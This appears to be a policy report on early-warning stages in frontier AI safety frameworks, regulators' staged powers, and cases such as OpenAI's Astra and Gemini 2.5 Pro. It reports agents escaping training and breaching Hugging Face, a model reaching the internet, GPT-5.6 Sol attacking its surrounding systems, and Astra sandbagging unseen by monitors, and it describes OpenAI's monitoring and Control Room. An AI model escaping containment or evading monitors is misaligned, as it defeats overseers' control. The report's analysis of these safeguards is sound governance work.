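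Preparing release safeguards is less disruptive because nobody has to stop work. According to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, the company was already assuming in December 2025 that its new models could pose High risk. It was training them to respond safely to harmful requests and planned an advisory council of experienced security practitioners. If the assumption had been wrong, OpenAI would have wasted some effort but still had the safeguards for a later model.

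Delay is the most burdensome duty a warning can impose on a developer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety concerns. A second pause, in September, lasted 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

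### Who declares the warning

If the warning level is a published score, the stage can start automatically when a model reaches it. If it depends on expert judgement, somebody has to declare it, and it makes sense to let any one of several people do so, such as the head of testing or an outside evaluator. Under the invented losses in the earlier table, a needless warning adds a loss of 1, while a warning about a real crossing prevents a loss of 60. At those figures, a developer could issue up to 60 needless warnings for each useful one without increasing its total losses.

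The companies' frameworks mostly leave such decisions to senior people. At OpenAI, leadership has the final say. Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who decides. Under version 2.0, corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved the response plan after an alert. The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph about internal reviews and escalation procedures, and it names no bodies. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls that section "thin".

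Without a formal declaration, outsiders can't tell which duties apply. On 18 August 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but OpenAI wrote that day only that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had made that determination, it was obliged to stop; otherwise, stopping was its choice.

### What happens if nobody can decide

The same August announcement contains a rule for deciding under uncertainty. OpenAI's monitoring system checks for signs that a model is stealing data, gaining unauthorised access or trying to defeat its safeguards.

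1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity.
3. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

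If both half-hours run out, the activity stops about an hour after the system first detects it. That seems fast enough for the kind of attack OpenAI has experienced. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, when a model in training reached the internet through a fault in the network settings, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

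The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, sets a deadline for meeting it, and specifies what happens if nobody does. Google DeepMind's alert threshold has no such default.

The 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts is hard to copy directly for capability findings. The teams can read a record of what a model just did in half an hour, but deciding what a model is *able* to do takes weeks of testing. Pausing an activity ends the immediate danger, but it doesn't remove a model's dangerous skill or prevent someone from stealing the weights.

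False alarms also waste far more time when each alert requires a long stoppage. If nine alerts in ten are false, a developer that stops a training run for an hour at each alert loses nine hours to false alarms for every real problem it catches, while one that stops work on a model for six weeks each time loses 54 weeks.

So the burden of proof and the deadline could carry over, but the default action should be lighter than a full pause. For example, a developer might restrict the model to monitored, isolated environments as soon as the warning starts, and give itself 30 days for further tests. If it couldn't show by then that the model was below the mandatory threshold, the developer would act as if the model had crossed that threshold. METR's template comes closest to this, because it includes a halt if a developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security is adequate.

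A deadline gives staff a reason to call an alert false when time is short. OpenAI's word "conclusively" offers some protection, but the research team whose work would stop is one of the three teams that respond, and the announcement does not specify who decides if the teams disagree. People who need the model for their work should not judge the evidence behind a capability warning.

OpenAI has since built a stricter default into its infrastructure. Its Control Room system must authorise a model's requests before the model can answer, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian news report. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Staff or a monitoring model can stop a task within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it works again. OpenAI applied this first to research on frontier models.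 With the same mechanism, a capability warning could make existing approvals expire, so each team would have to justify its use of the model again.

### Holding a model where it is

Another light default is a safety review between stages, like those OpenAI described in November 2026. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it is less sure that a model will behave as intended, so it depends mainly on containment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, limits their privileges, and has its strongest models try to escape. In internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding system and live monitoring.

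A capability warning could therefore require the developer to keep the model at its current stage until the question is settled. This disrupts little in research, where few people depend on the model yet. It is more disruptive once employees use the model every day, and a hold alone doesn't remove the access they already have. In that case the developer might have to move the model back a stage.

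OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which does not guarantee that the group will see each one. That review should be compulsory during a warning stage.

OpenAI is also working towards a check within the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities are hard to predict. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company also tracks how often a model shows signs of misalignment during training, and uses these signs to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. A developer could track a capability score alongside these signs with fairly little extra effort.

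### Who can end a warning, and on what evidence

A warning stage can end when the model is found to have crossed the mandatory threshold, at which point the full duties apply. It can also end in a stand-down, when new evidence shows that the threshold isn't near. Finishing the safeguards doesn't by itself justify a stand-down, although it removes much of the urgency.

A single lower score on a retest is poor evidence that a model is below the warning level. If the model's true ability is exactly at that level, it has about an even chance of scoring below it on any one test. A developer that retests the model three times has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one score below the level. The developer should therefore set the number of retests in advance and combine all the results, including the one that triggered the warning.

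A stand-down should also apply only to the version the developer tested, because clearing one version provides little evidence about the next, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

Ending a warning should be harder than starting one, because a mistaken stand-down removes protections when the developer may need them. At a minimum, somebody outside the team that built the model should have to agree, and an outside evaluator is better placed than a colleague to refuse. The warning should also end when a condition is met, not on a set date. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described the August stoppage in these terms, saying staff could not continue their workloads for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

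A developer can also lift a warning partially. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its second pause but kept the models disconnected from the internet. This approach suits cases where new evidence has removed one concern but left another.

### Raising the level after a model has reached it

Google DeepMind allows itself to update an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the CCL. This policy is sound because the first threshold is an estimate, made before anyone has studied a model at that level. If it is far too low, every later model will set it off, and staff will learn to ignore it.

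The company might raise the warning level because reaching it is inconvenient, since it uses the same internal analysis to judge both how dangerous the model is and whether the level was set too low. Small increases also add up. In the eight-hour example, three successive increases of 25% would take the warning level from 2.2 hours to 4.3. In the worst case, a model could then score just under the warning level on one test and cross the mandatory threshold before the next.

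Google DeepMind's response to the same situation was more cautious in version 2.0. If a model set off the alert while still quite far from the CCL, the plan might include further capability assessments to show when stronger protections were needed. The passage on alerts also stated that the plan might include pausing deployment or development if the available safeguards weren't good enough. Version 3.1 omits this statement from the corresponding passage, although Google DeepMind must still judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a CCL.

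The buffer formula can help distinguish a justified increase in the warning level from one made for convenience. A developer that wants a higher level should have to show which of the formula's five inputs has changed. Good reasons would include safeguards that can be put in place faster, monthly tests, or evidence that the score standing for the mandatory threshold was too low. If no input has changed, the old level was right and the model has reached it.

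Even a justified increase should apply only to later models. The model that set off the alert can leave the warning stage through a stand-down, which requires evidence about that model.

### Exceptions for competitors

The duties are also weaker if a developer can drop them because of what its rivals do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company would consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause applies only if the overall level of risk does not increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

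The argument for such a clause, and for Google DeepMind's similar allowance, is that strict safeguards add little when an equally dangerous model is already available without them. Google DeepMind reasons similarly about its recommended security levels, which it expects to be of "limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them.

Critics answer that the clause encourages the behaviour it responds to. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme AI risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone".

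The companies' argument is reasonable for a single release, but it fails when several developers rely on it, because each release with weaker safeguards gives the next company a reason to weaken its own. The argument also requires a developer to know that a rival's model is equally dangerous, which is hard to establish from outside when even the developer's own model is difficult to assess.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop. Its earlier policy was a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. (METR's count of eight frameworks with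 conditions for halting dates from before this change.)

The argument for that condition is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic is at least open about a limit that probably applied to the old pledge too, since a company can rewrite its own policy. Nathan Calvin's charge implies that the old promise was valuable because it was unilateral. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when several developers are closely matched, which is when each is most tempted to cut corners.

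The competitive argument applies mainly to delay, the last row of the table. Running more tests barely reduces a developer's lead, and the developer can't learn from a rival's release how close its own model is to a threshold. Security work reduces the lead more, but it also stops rivals from stealing the model. A developer that won't promise to pause alone could still promise to carry out the duties that slow it less, regardless of what its competitors do.

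## Warning regulators and giving them staged powers

A developer that keeps this promise can still leave everyone outside the company unprepared. Software companies, hospitals and governments need time too, and a regulator can't act on a model it doesn't know about. So it matters whether each set of rules makes a developer report a dangerous capability that it only suspects, and what the regulator can do with the report.

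Some companies have voluntarily promised to notify governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. Anthropic committed to notify a US government body about any model that needed more than ASL-2 security, and Google DeepMind committed to share information with authorities when a model reached a CCL. Zhang and colleagues argue that such notices give regulators advance warning that a model is approaching a dangerous level. As worded, though, Google DeepMind's commitment applies only once a model has reached the CCL. Anthropic's notice can come earlier, because the company may apply ASL-3 protections while still unsure whether a model needs them, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

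### Early notice in the EU

The AI Act contains one duty to report in advance, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the Act's main condition for systemic risk, "high-impact capabilities", or after it learns that the model will meet it. The Act presumes that any model above its computing threshold of 10^25 operations has these capabilities.

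*Recital 112*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains why this can work. Training a large model takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the computing power at the start, so they can know before training ends, and often before it begins, that the model will pass the threshold.

Training a leading model now routinely takes more than 10^25 operations, so the notice gives the Commission early warning that another large model is coming but does not indicate what the model might be able to do. A similar duty to give notice of cyberattack skills would be much harder to comply with, because no developer can predict those skills from its computing budget.

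A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If it doesn't substantiate the argument, the classification stands, so the burden of proof is on the provider, as in METR's template. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The provider can then ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only with new, objective and detailed reasons, which is in effect a strict stand-down rule.

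### From suspicion to restriction

The AI Act also lets people outside the company report suspicions to regulators. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

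The panel can issue an alert on suspicion, but only if a simple majority of its members agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. This is a high bar for an early warning, and the opposite of letting any one of several people declare one. The reason given in the rules is the possible consequences for the provider. That is fair, since an alert brings a named company to the attention of an authority that can fine it, so a false alarm does more harm than one inside the company. But a small group of members could reasonably have the power to start the first, mildest step.

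The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on an alert or close it, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). If the office asks for more information, it doesn't have to treat the alert as complete until the information arrives.

The Commission can request information under *Article 91*, conduct evaluations under *Article 92*, and take measures against a model under *Article 93*. In July 2026 it added detailed procedures and an emergency power in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

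| Power | What the Commission needs first | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | A need to assess compliance, or a substantiated request from the panel | Demand documents by a deadline, with fines for misleading answers |
| Evaluation | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate, particularly after an alert | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts |
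| Mitigation | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Request safeguards, or make the provider's own offer binding |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate | Request that the provider limit the model's availability or take it off the market |
| Interim measures | An urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | Order temporary steps, including keeping a model off the market |

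Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the foundation of the system, because the AI Office can't judge a provider's compliance without knowing what its models can do. The power to evaluate goes much further. Unlike OpenAI's outside evaluators, who had to negotiate for their access, the Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's evaluators.

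The Commission may have difficulty finding people to use that access. When it appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects independence, but it could count against organisations such as METR and Apollo, which have some of the most relevant experience partly because they work with developers.

The evidence requirements mostly rise with the severity of the step, which suits a staged warning. However, *Article 93* doesn't require a worrying evaluation before a recall, although it does before the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk. In practice, the Commission would probably want at least as much evidence for a recall. The emergency power also depends on an apparent breach of the Act. Having a dangerous capability isn't a breach, so the power might not cover a provider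 that had followed every rule and still produced an alarming model. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern the market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model used only inside the company.

The process may also be too slow. In the eight-hour example, the developer's worst-case lead time was two months. The AI Office's two weeks would use about a quarter of that, and the Office must then consult the board of member-state representatives before evaluating anything. The process could fit into the remaining time only if the provider gave access quickly and the tests were ready.

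The Commission has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it isn't clear which of those powers, if any, it has used. Articles 90 to 93 don't require it to announce an alert, a request for information or an evaluation, so outsiders could easily miss one.

### Forecasts and trigger points in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to an early report about a particular danger. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show compliance another way. The Code covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

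A signatory has to define risk tiers and estimate when it might develop a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. Zhang and colleagues see this estimate as a way for authorities to plan their response in advance. The estimate doesn't depend on a test result, so a developer can't delay it by testing late.

However, forecasts go out of date quickly. When AISI cut its estimated doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7, the expected time to reach a tier that was two doublings away fell from 16 months to a little over nine. A forecast is useful to an authority only if the developer updates it whenever the trend changes.

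The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and safeguards that may work less well than expected. The allowance e in the buffer formula covers much the same errors. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so two signatories with the same tier could start preparing at very different times.

Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points, which a developer might define by training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. For example, it could run a short set of cyber tests each time training compute doubles and again before giving all its staff access to the model. Once the developer has set its trigger points, skipping a test breaks its own framework, even if nobody suspected a problem.

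### What American states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents. Under SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, developers have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

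An incident is something that has happened, such as a loss of control that injures people. A capability finding is a conclusion about what a model could do, and a suspicion is weaker than a finding. OpenAI's August notice about Astra concerned a capability. SB 53 distinguishes incidents from capability findings. A developer must report an incident if a model deceives it to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to bring it out.

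SB 53 does have one channel for findings. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A suspicion could reach the state this way if the developer included it in the assessment. But three months is longer than the worst-case lead time in the eight-hour example, so the summary might arrive after the model had crossed the threshold.

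The two laws mainly require transparency and give the states nothing like the EU's series of powers. A developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and New York's penalties for repeat violations go up to $3 million. A state that received a worrying summary could ask questions and alert others, but the laws don't set out any step beyond that.

### China's emergency levels

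China has a more developed system of official warnings, though it built the system for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law grades warnings as blue, yellow, orange or red, from least to most serious, according to how urgent the emergency is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. At blue and yellow, local authorities gather information, ask experts to assess what is likely to happen and alert the public. At orange and red, they also put rescue teams on standby and may evacuate people.

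This is a true staged warning because the lower colours apply before the disaster and carry their own limited duties. The rules for AI include only part of this system. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September the standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services, with ten incident categories and four severity levels. The levels apply to incidents, so a model that is close to a dangerous capability but hasn't caused any trouble isn't assigned one.

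Zhang and colleagues propose a way to fill this gap. They compare developers' safety frameworks with the four phases of Chinese emergency management: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Capability thresholds with planned safeguards fit the prevention phase, and regular tests for dangerous capabilities fit the monitoring phase. The frameworks contribute much less to the other two.

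Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests with the China Earthquake Administration's monitoring of seismic activity. Both are meant to give early warning, but an earthquake agency runs its own instruments, whereas an AI regulator depends on tests that the company it supervises chooses, runs and interprets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-auditing can lead to underreporting.

Chinese regulators have an advantage over most Western ones because, since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The current standard covers 31 risks, mostly about content, discrimination and reliability. An early draft also mentioned self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic risk to the assessment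 and requiring each provider to have a framework with several thresholds above its current model's level.

Regulators would then see capability results before release without needing a new institution, though they would still see little about models that a company uses only internally. The change would be substantial even so, because only three of the thirteen Chinese developers surveyed by the consultancy Concordia AI had published results from risk evaluations.

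Chinese agencies have already followed a warning with a limited restriction. In February and March 2026, two government cybersecurity bodies warned that OpenClaw, the AI agent that later identified AISI as its tester, could delete important data or fall under an attacker's control. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies but did not ban it everywhere. They were responding to how people had deployed an existing product, which is easier to observe than the capabilities of an unreleased model.

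### Passing the warning to people who can prepare

A report that reaches only the regulator doesn't help the people who have to defend themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien and colleagues (2024), therefore proposed a US clearinghouse for evidence of dual-use capabilities, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. Developers and outside testers would send the evidence to a government coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass the important reports to agencies and companies able to analyse them further or respond.

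Coordinated disclosure comes from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to issue a fix. The comparison works best for cyberattacks, because defenders warned about a new model can use the time to find and repair weaknesses. It works less well for biology, where vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take far longer than any likely lead time. A software fix also removes the flaw, whereas warning people about one model doesn't stop another developer from building a model with the same capability. The time defenders gain therefore depends on how far behind the other developers are.

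### Pachocki's measure and OpenAI's thresholds

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed ways to slow development when safeguards fall behind. On 22 November OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to compare models by perplexity. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76.

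Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until their monitoring of AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Loss is useful as an early warning because a developer can measure it when pretraining (the main training run) ends, before reinforcement learning and most tests of dangerous capabilities. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who prefers loss to computing power for this reason.

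Loss can also miss most of the improvements that matter. thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. During those years OpenAI's models improved mainly through reasoning and other training after the main run. A warning level based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of this progress. Pachocki accepts that the measure leaves such advances out, so he wants to combine it with others.

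He also notes that no one knows the lowest loss a model could reach. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in ability. This is a problem for a safety buffer, which needs a scale where equal steps mean roughly equal progress. A buffer of 0.05 might be ample at a loss of 0.90 but much too small at 0.70.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they use different data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength, but thinks limits based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

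On 30 November OpenAI proposed successive capability thresholds to the industry. It also called for limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. These limits could change as safety methods and human abilities improve. InfoCom noted that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Until those questions are settled, a developer approaching the first threshold is not required to tell anyone.

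### Amodei's proposals for legislation

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also published on 30 November, went further on the role of government. In it, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. In June, Amodei had argued for treating AI models somewhat like aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release that fails safety standards.

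InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes a proposal under which developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests. The law would also allow training or deployment to be blocked if a model's capabilities passed set thresholds and its safeguards hadn't kept up.

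Risk assessments before training would give an authority information while a capability was still only a forecast. The outline provides for testing and blocking, but doesn't specify what an authority could require if test results were unclear. A law based on it could borrow the EU's intermediate steps.

Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait begins whether or not anyone suspects a danger, so a developer can't avoid it by testing less. It also guarantees evaluators time to work, but it delays harmless models along with dangerous ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law,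 so the trial won't show much about how burdensome the full wait would be.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Legislation may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

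### Why a developer might stay silent

An early report is most useful when someone can use the extra time. It also creates risks for the developer, some of which also affect the public. A detailed account of what a model can do would help a thief decide which weights to steal and would show competitors what is possible. The EU's rules require outside experts to protect confidential material, but each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

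The first report can therefore be short. An authority needs to know the capability tested, the score, the warning level and the date of the next test. It rarely needs the prompts or methods that produced the result, so the developer can keep those until the authority has a reason to evaluate the model.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because if a model later causes harm, a written suspicion is evidence that the company knew about the danger. Amodei would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. That preserves a strong reason to be careful, but it could also make lawyers wary of putting early doubts in writing. Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Extending that principle to capability warnings would help, as long as courts could still obtain the underlying test results.

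The worst outcome is that a developer avoids finding out whether its model has dangerous capabilities. To use invented figures, suppose it thinks a thorough test has a 20% chance of producing a result it must report, and that the report would lead to a delay costing $100 million. The test then has an expected cost of $20 million, which is twenty times the maximum penalty under SB 53. If the law required reports but not tests, a company that considered only money would skip the test.

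Larger fines change this calculation, but only if the test is compulsory. Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so even a one-in-thirty chance of the full fine would match the expected cost of testing. A duty to test at fixed trigger points is better than a duty to report suspicions, because an authority can check whether a test took place much more easily than it can prove what somebody suspected. Embedded evaluators and the EU's scientific panel also help, since they can raise concerns that the company has chosen not to pursue.

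Developers may overestimate how much a warning will hurt them. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to Gupta. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as the company announced several other things at the same time. The authority's response to the first few reports will probably have more influence. If it blocks a model over an uncertain result, other developers will learn to report only what they can no longer deny, whereas responding with questions and further tests would give them less reason to hide such results.

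## What happened when developers warned early

Nobody knows yet how an authority would respond to early reports, but developers have already responded to some of their own. Since the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have issued warnings or taken precautions over at least seven models that might have been near or past a mandatory threshold. Most of what is known about these cases comes from the developers, who chose the tests, ran most of them, interpreted the results and decided what to publish. Outsiders have checked only a few of the findings.

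### Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of Astra showed large gains in coding and cyberattack skills. After considering these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. It announced this the next day, while testing continued.

OpenAI immediately paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, encryption, and limits on the model's access to networks and tools. Automated monitors began checking the reasoning of every Astra agent, including during training and evaluation, so that staff could interrupt risky activity. The company also promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

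It is hard to tell how much of this OpenAI would have done because of the warning alone. The company had been tightening its research systems since the Hugging Face break-in in July, which did not involve Astra, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the Astra controls as a further step. The two-week training pause, which covered some of Astra's training, was a response to the break-in. A developer that hadn't just had a serious incident might have reacted less strongly.

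Over the next few weeks, OpenAI gathered three main kinds of evidence. Astra got full marks on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI didn't fully trust this score because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. Staff therefore built a similar test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a widely used, well-protected browser and the core of a similarly popular and well-protected operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to give the model ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and built working attacks, taking less than two days for each. Its first working browser attack was on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, so the experts asked it to adapt the attack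 to the official release, and it did.

Outside testing gave more mixed results. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

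A model can reach the Critical level by developing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular probably mean slightly different things by "hardened", and a stricter reader could have left Astra in the doubtful range. The finding is still fairly believable, because it obliged OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards during development and before release. (A Critical label also advertises how powerful a model is, so the company's incentives didn't all point one way.)

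After the warning, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, and on 1 September, 25 days after the warning, it declared that Astra had reached the threshold. Release began on 3 September. The company judged the new safeguards sufficient, partly because Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%. Only a small group of testers initially got access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

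OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed it to evade the monitors, so this isn't evidence that Astra hides its abilities of its own accord. The result is still worrying for future warnings, because a later model that did hide its abilities could score below a warning level without anyone knowing.

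Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* confirms that OpenAI had announced in August that it was slowing the release. Without an original release date, outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the alert that stayed on

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released it without a safety report, which critics saw as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. A week later, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

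The card included the results by 9 May, when Google updated it. The model had passed the alert threshold for the company's cyber CCL, which then covered models that could help attackers cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. On a new benchmark, the model solved 11 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL because it failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considered representative of real attacks. Google thought a revised version might reach the CCL within "the next few months".

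The response plan was to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. When Google released a new version of the model in May, it repeated some of the cyber tests and found roughly the same performance. In the other risk areas, it relied on the earlier version's results, which had been below the alert thresholds. Alert thresholds are meant to direct testing in this way to the area where a model is closest to danger. But the public learned of the alert only after the model was in use.

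Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported in August that Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning model, had also reached the cyber alert threshold, and that Google had now deployed safeguards. Deep Think solved the same number of hard challenges, 4 of 12. But Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 in November, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

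The reasoning in the May card implied that a model that solved nearly all the hard challenges would be at or near the CCL. But Google had since introduced a second set of 13 challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. It had also rewritten the CCL in September, replacing the tenfold cost reduction with "sufficient uplift" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". On this basis, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had met the alert threshold but not reached the CCL.

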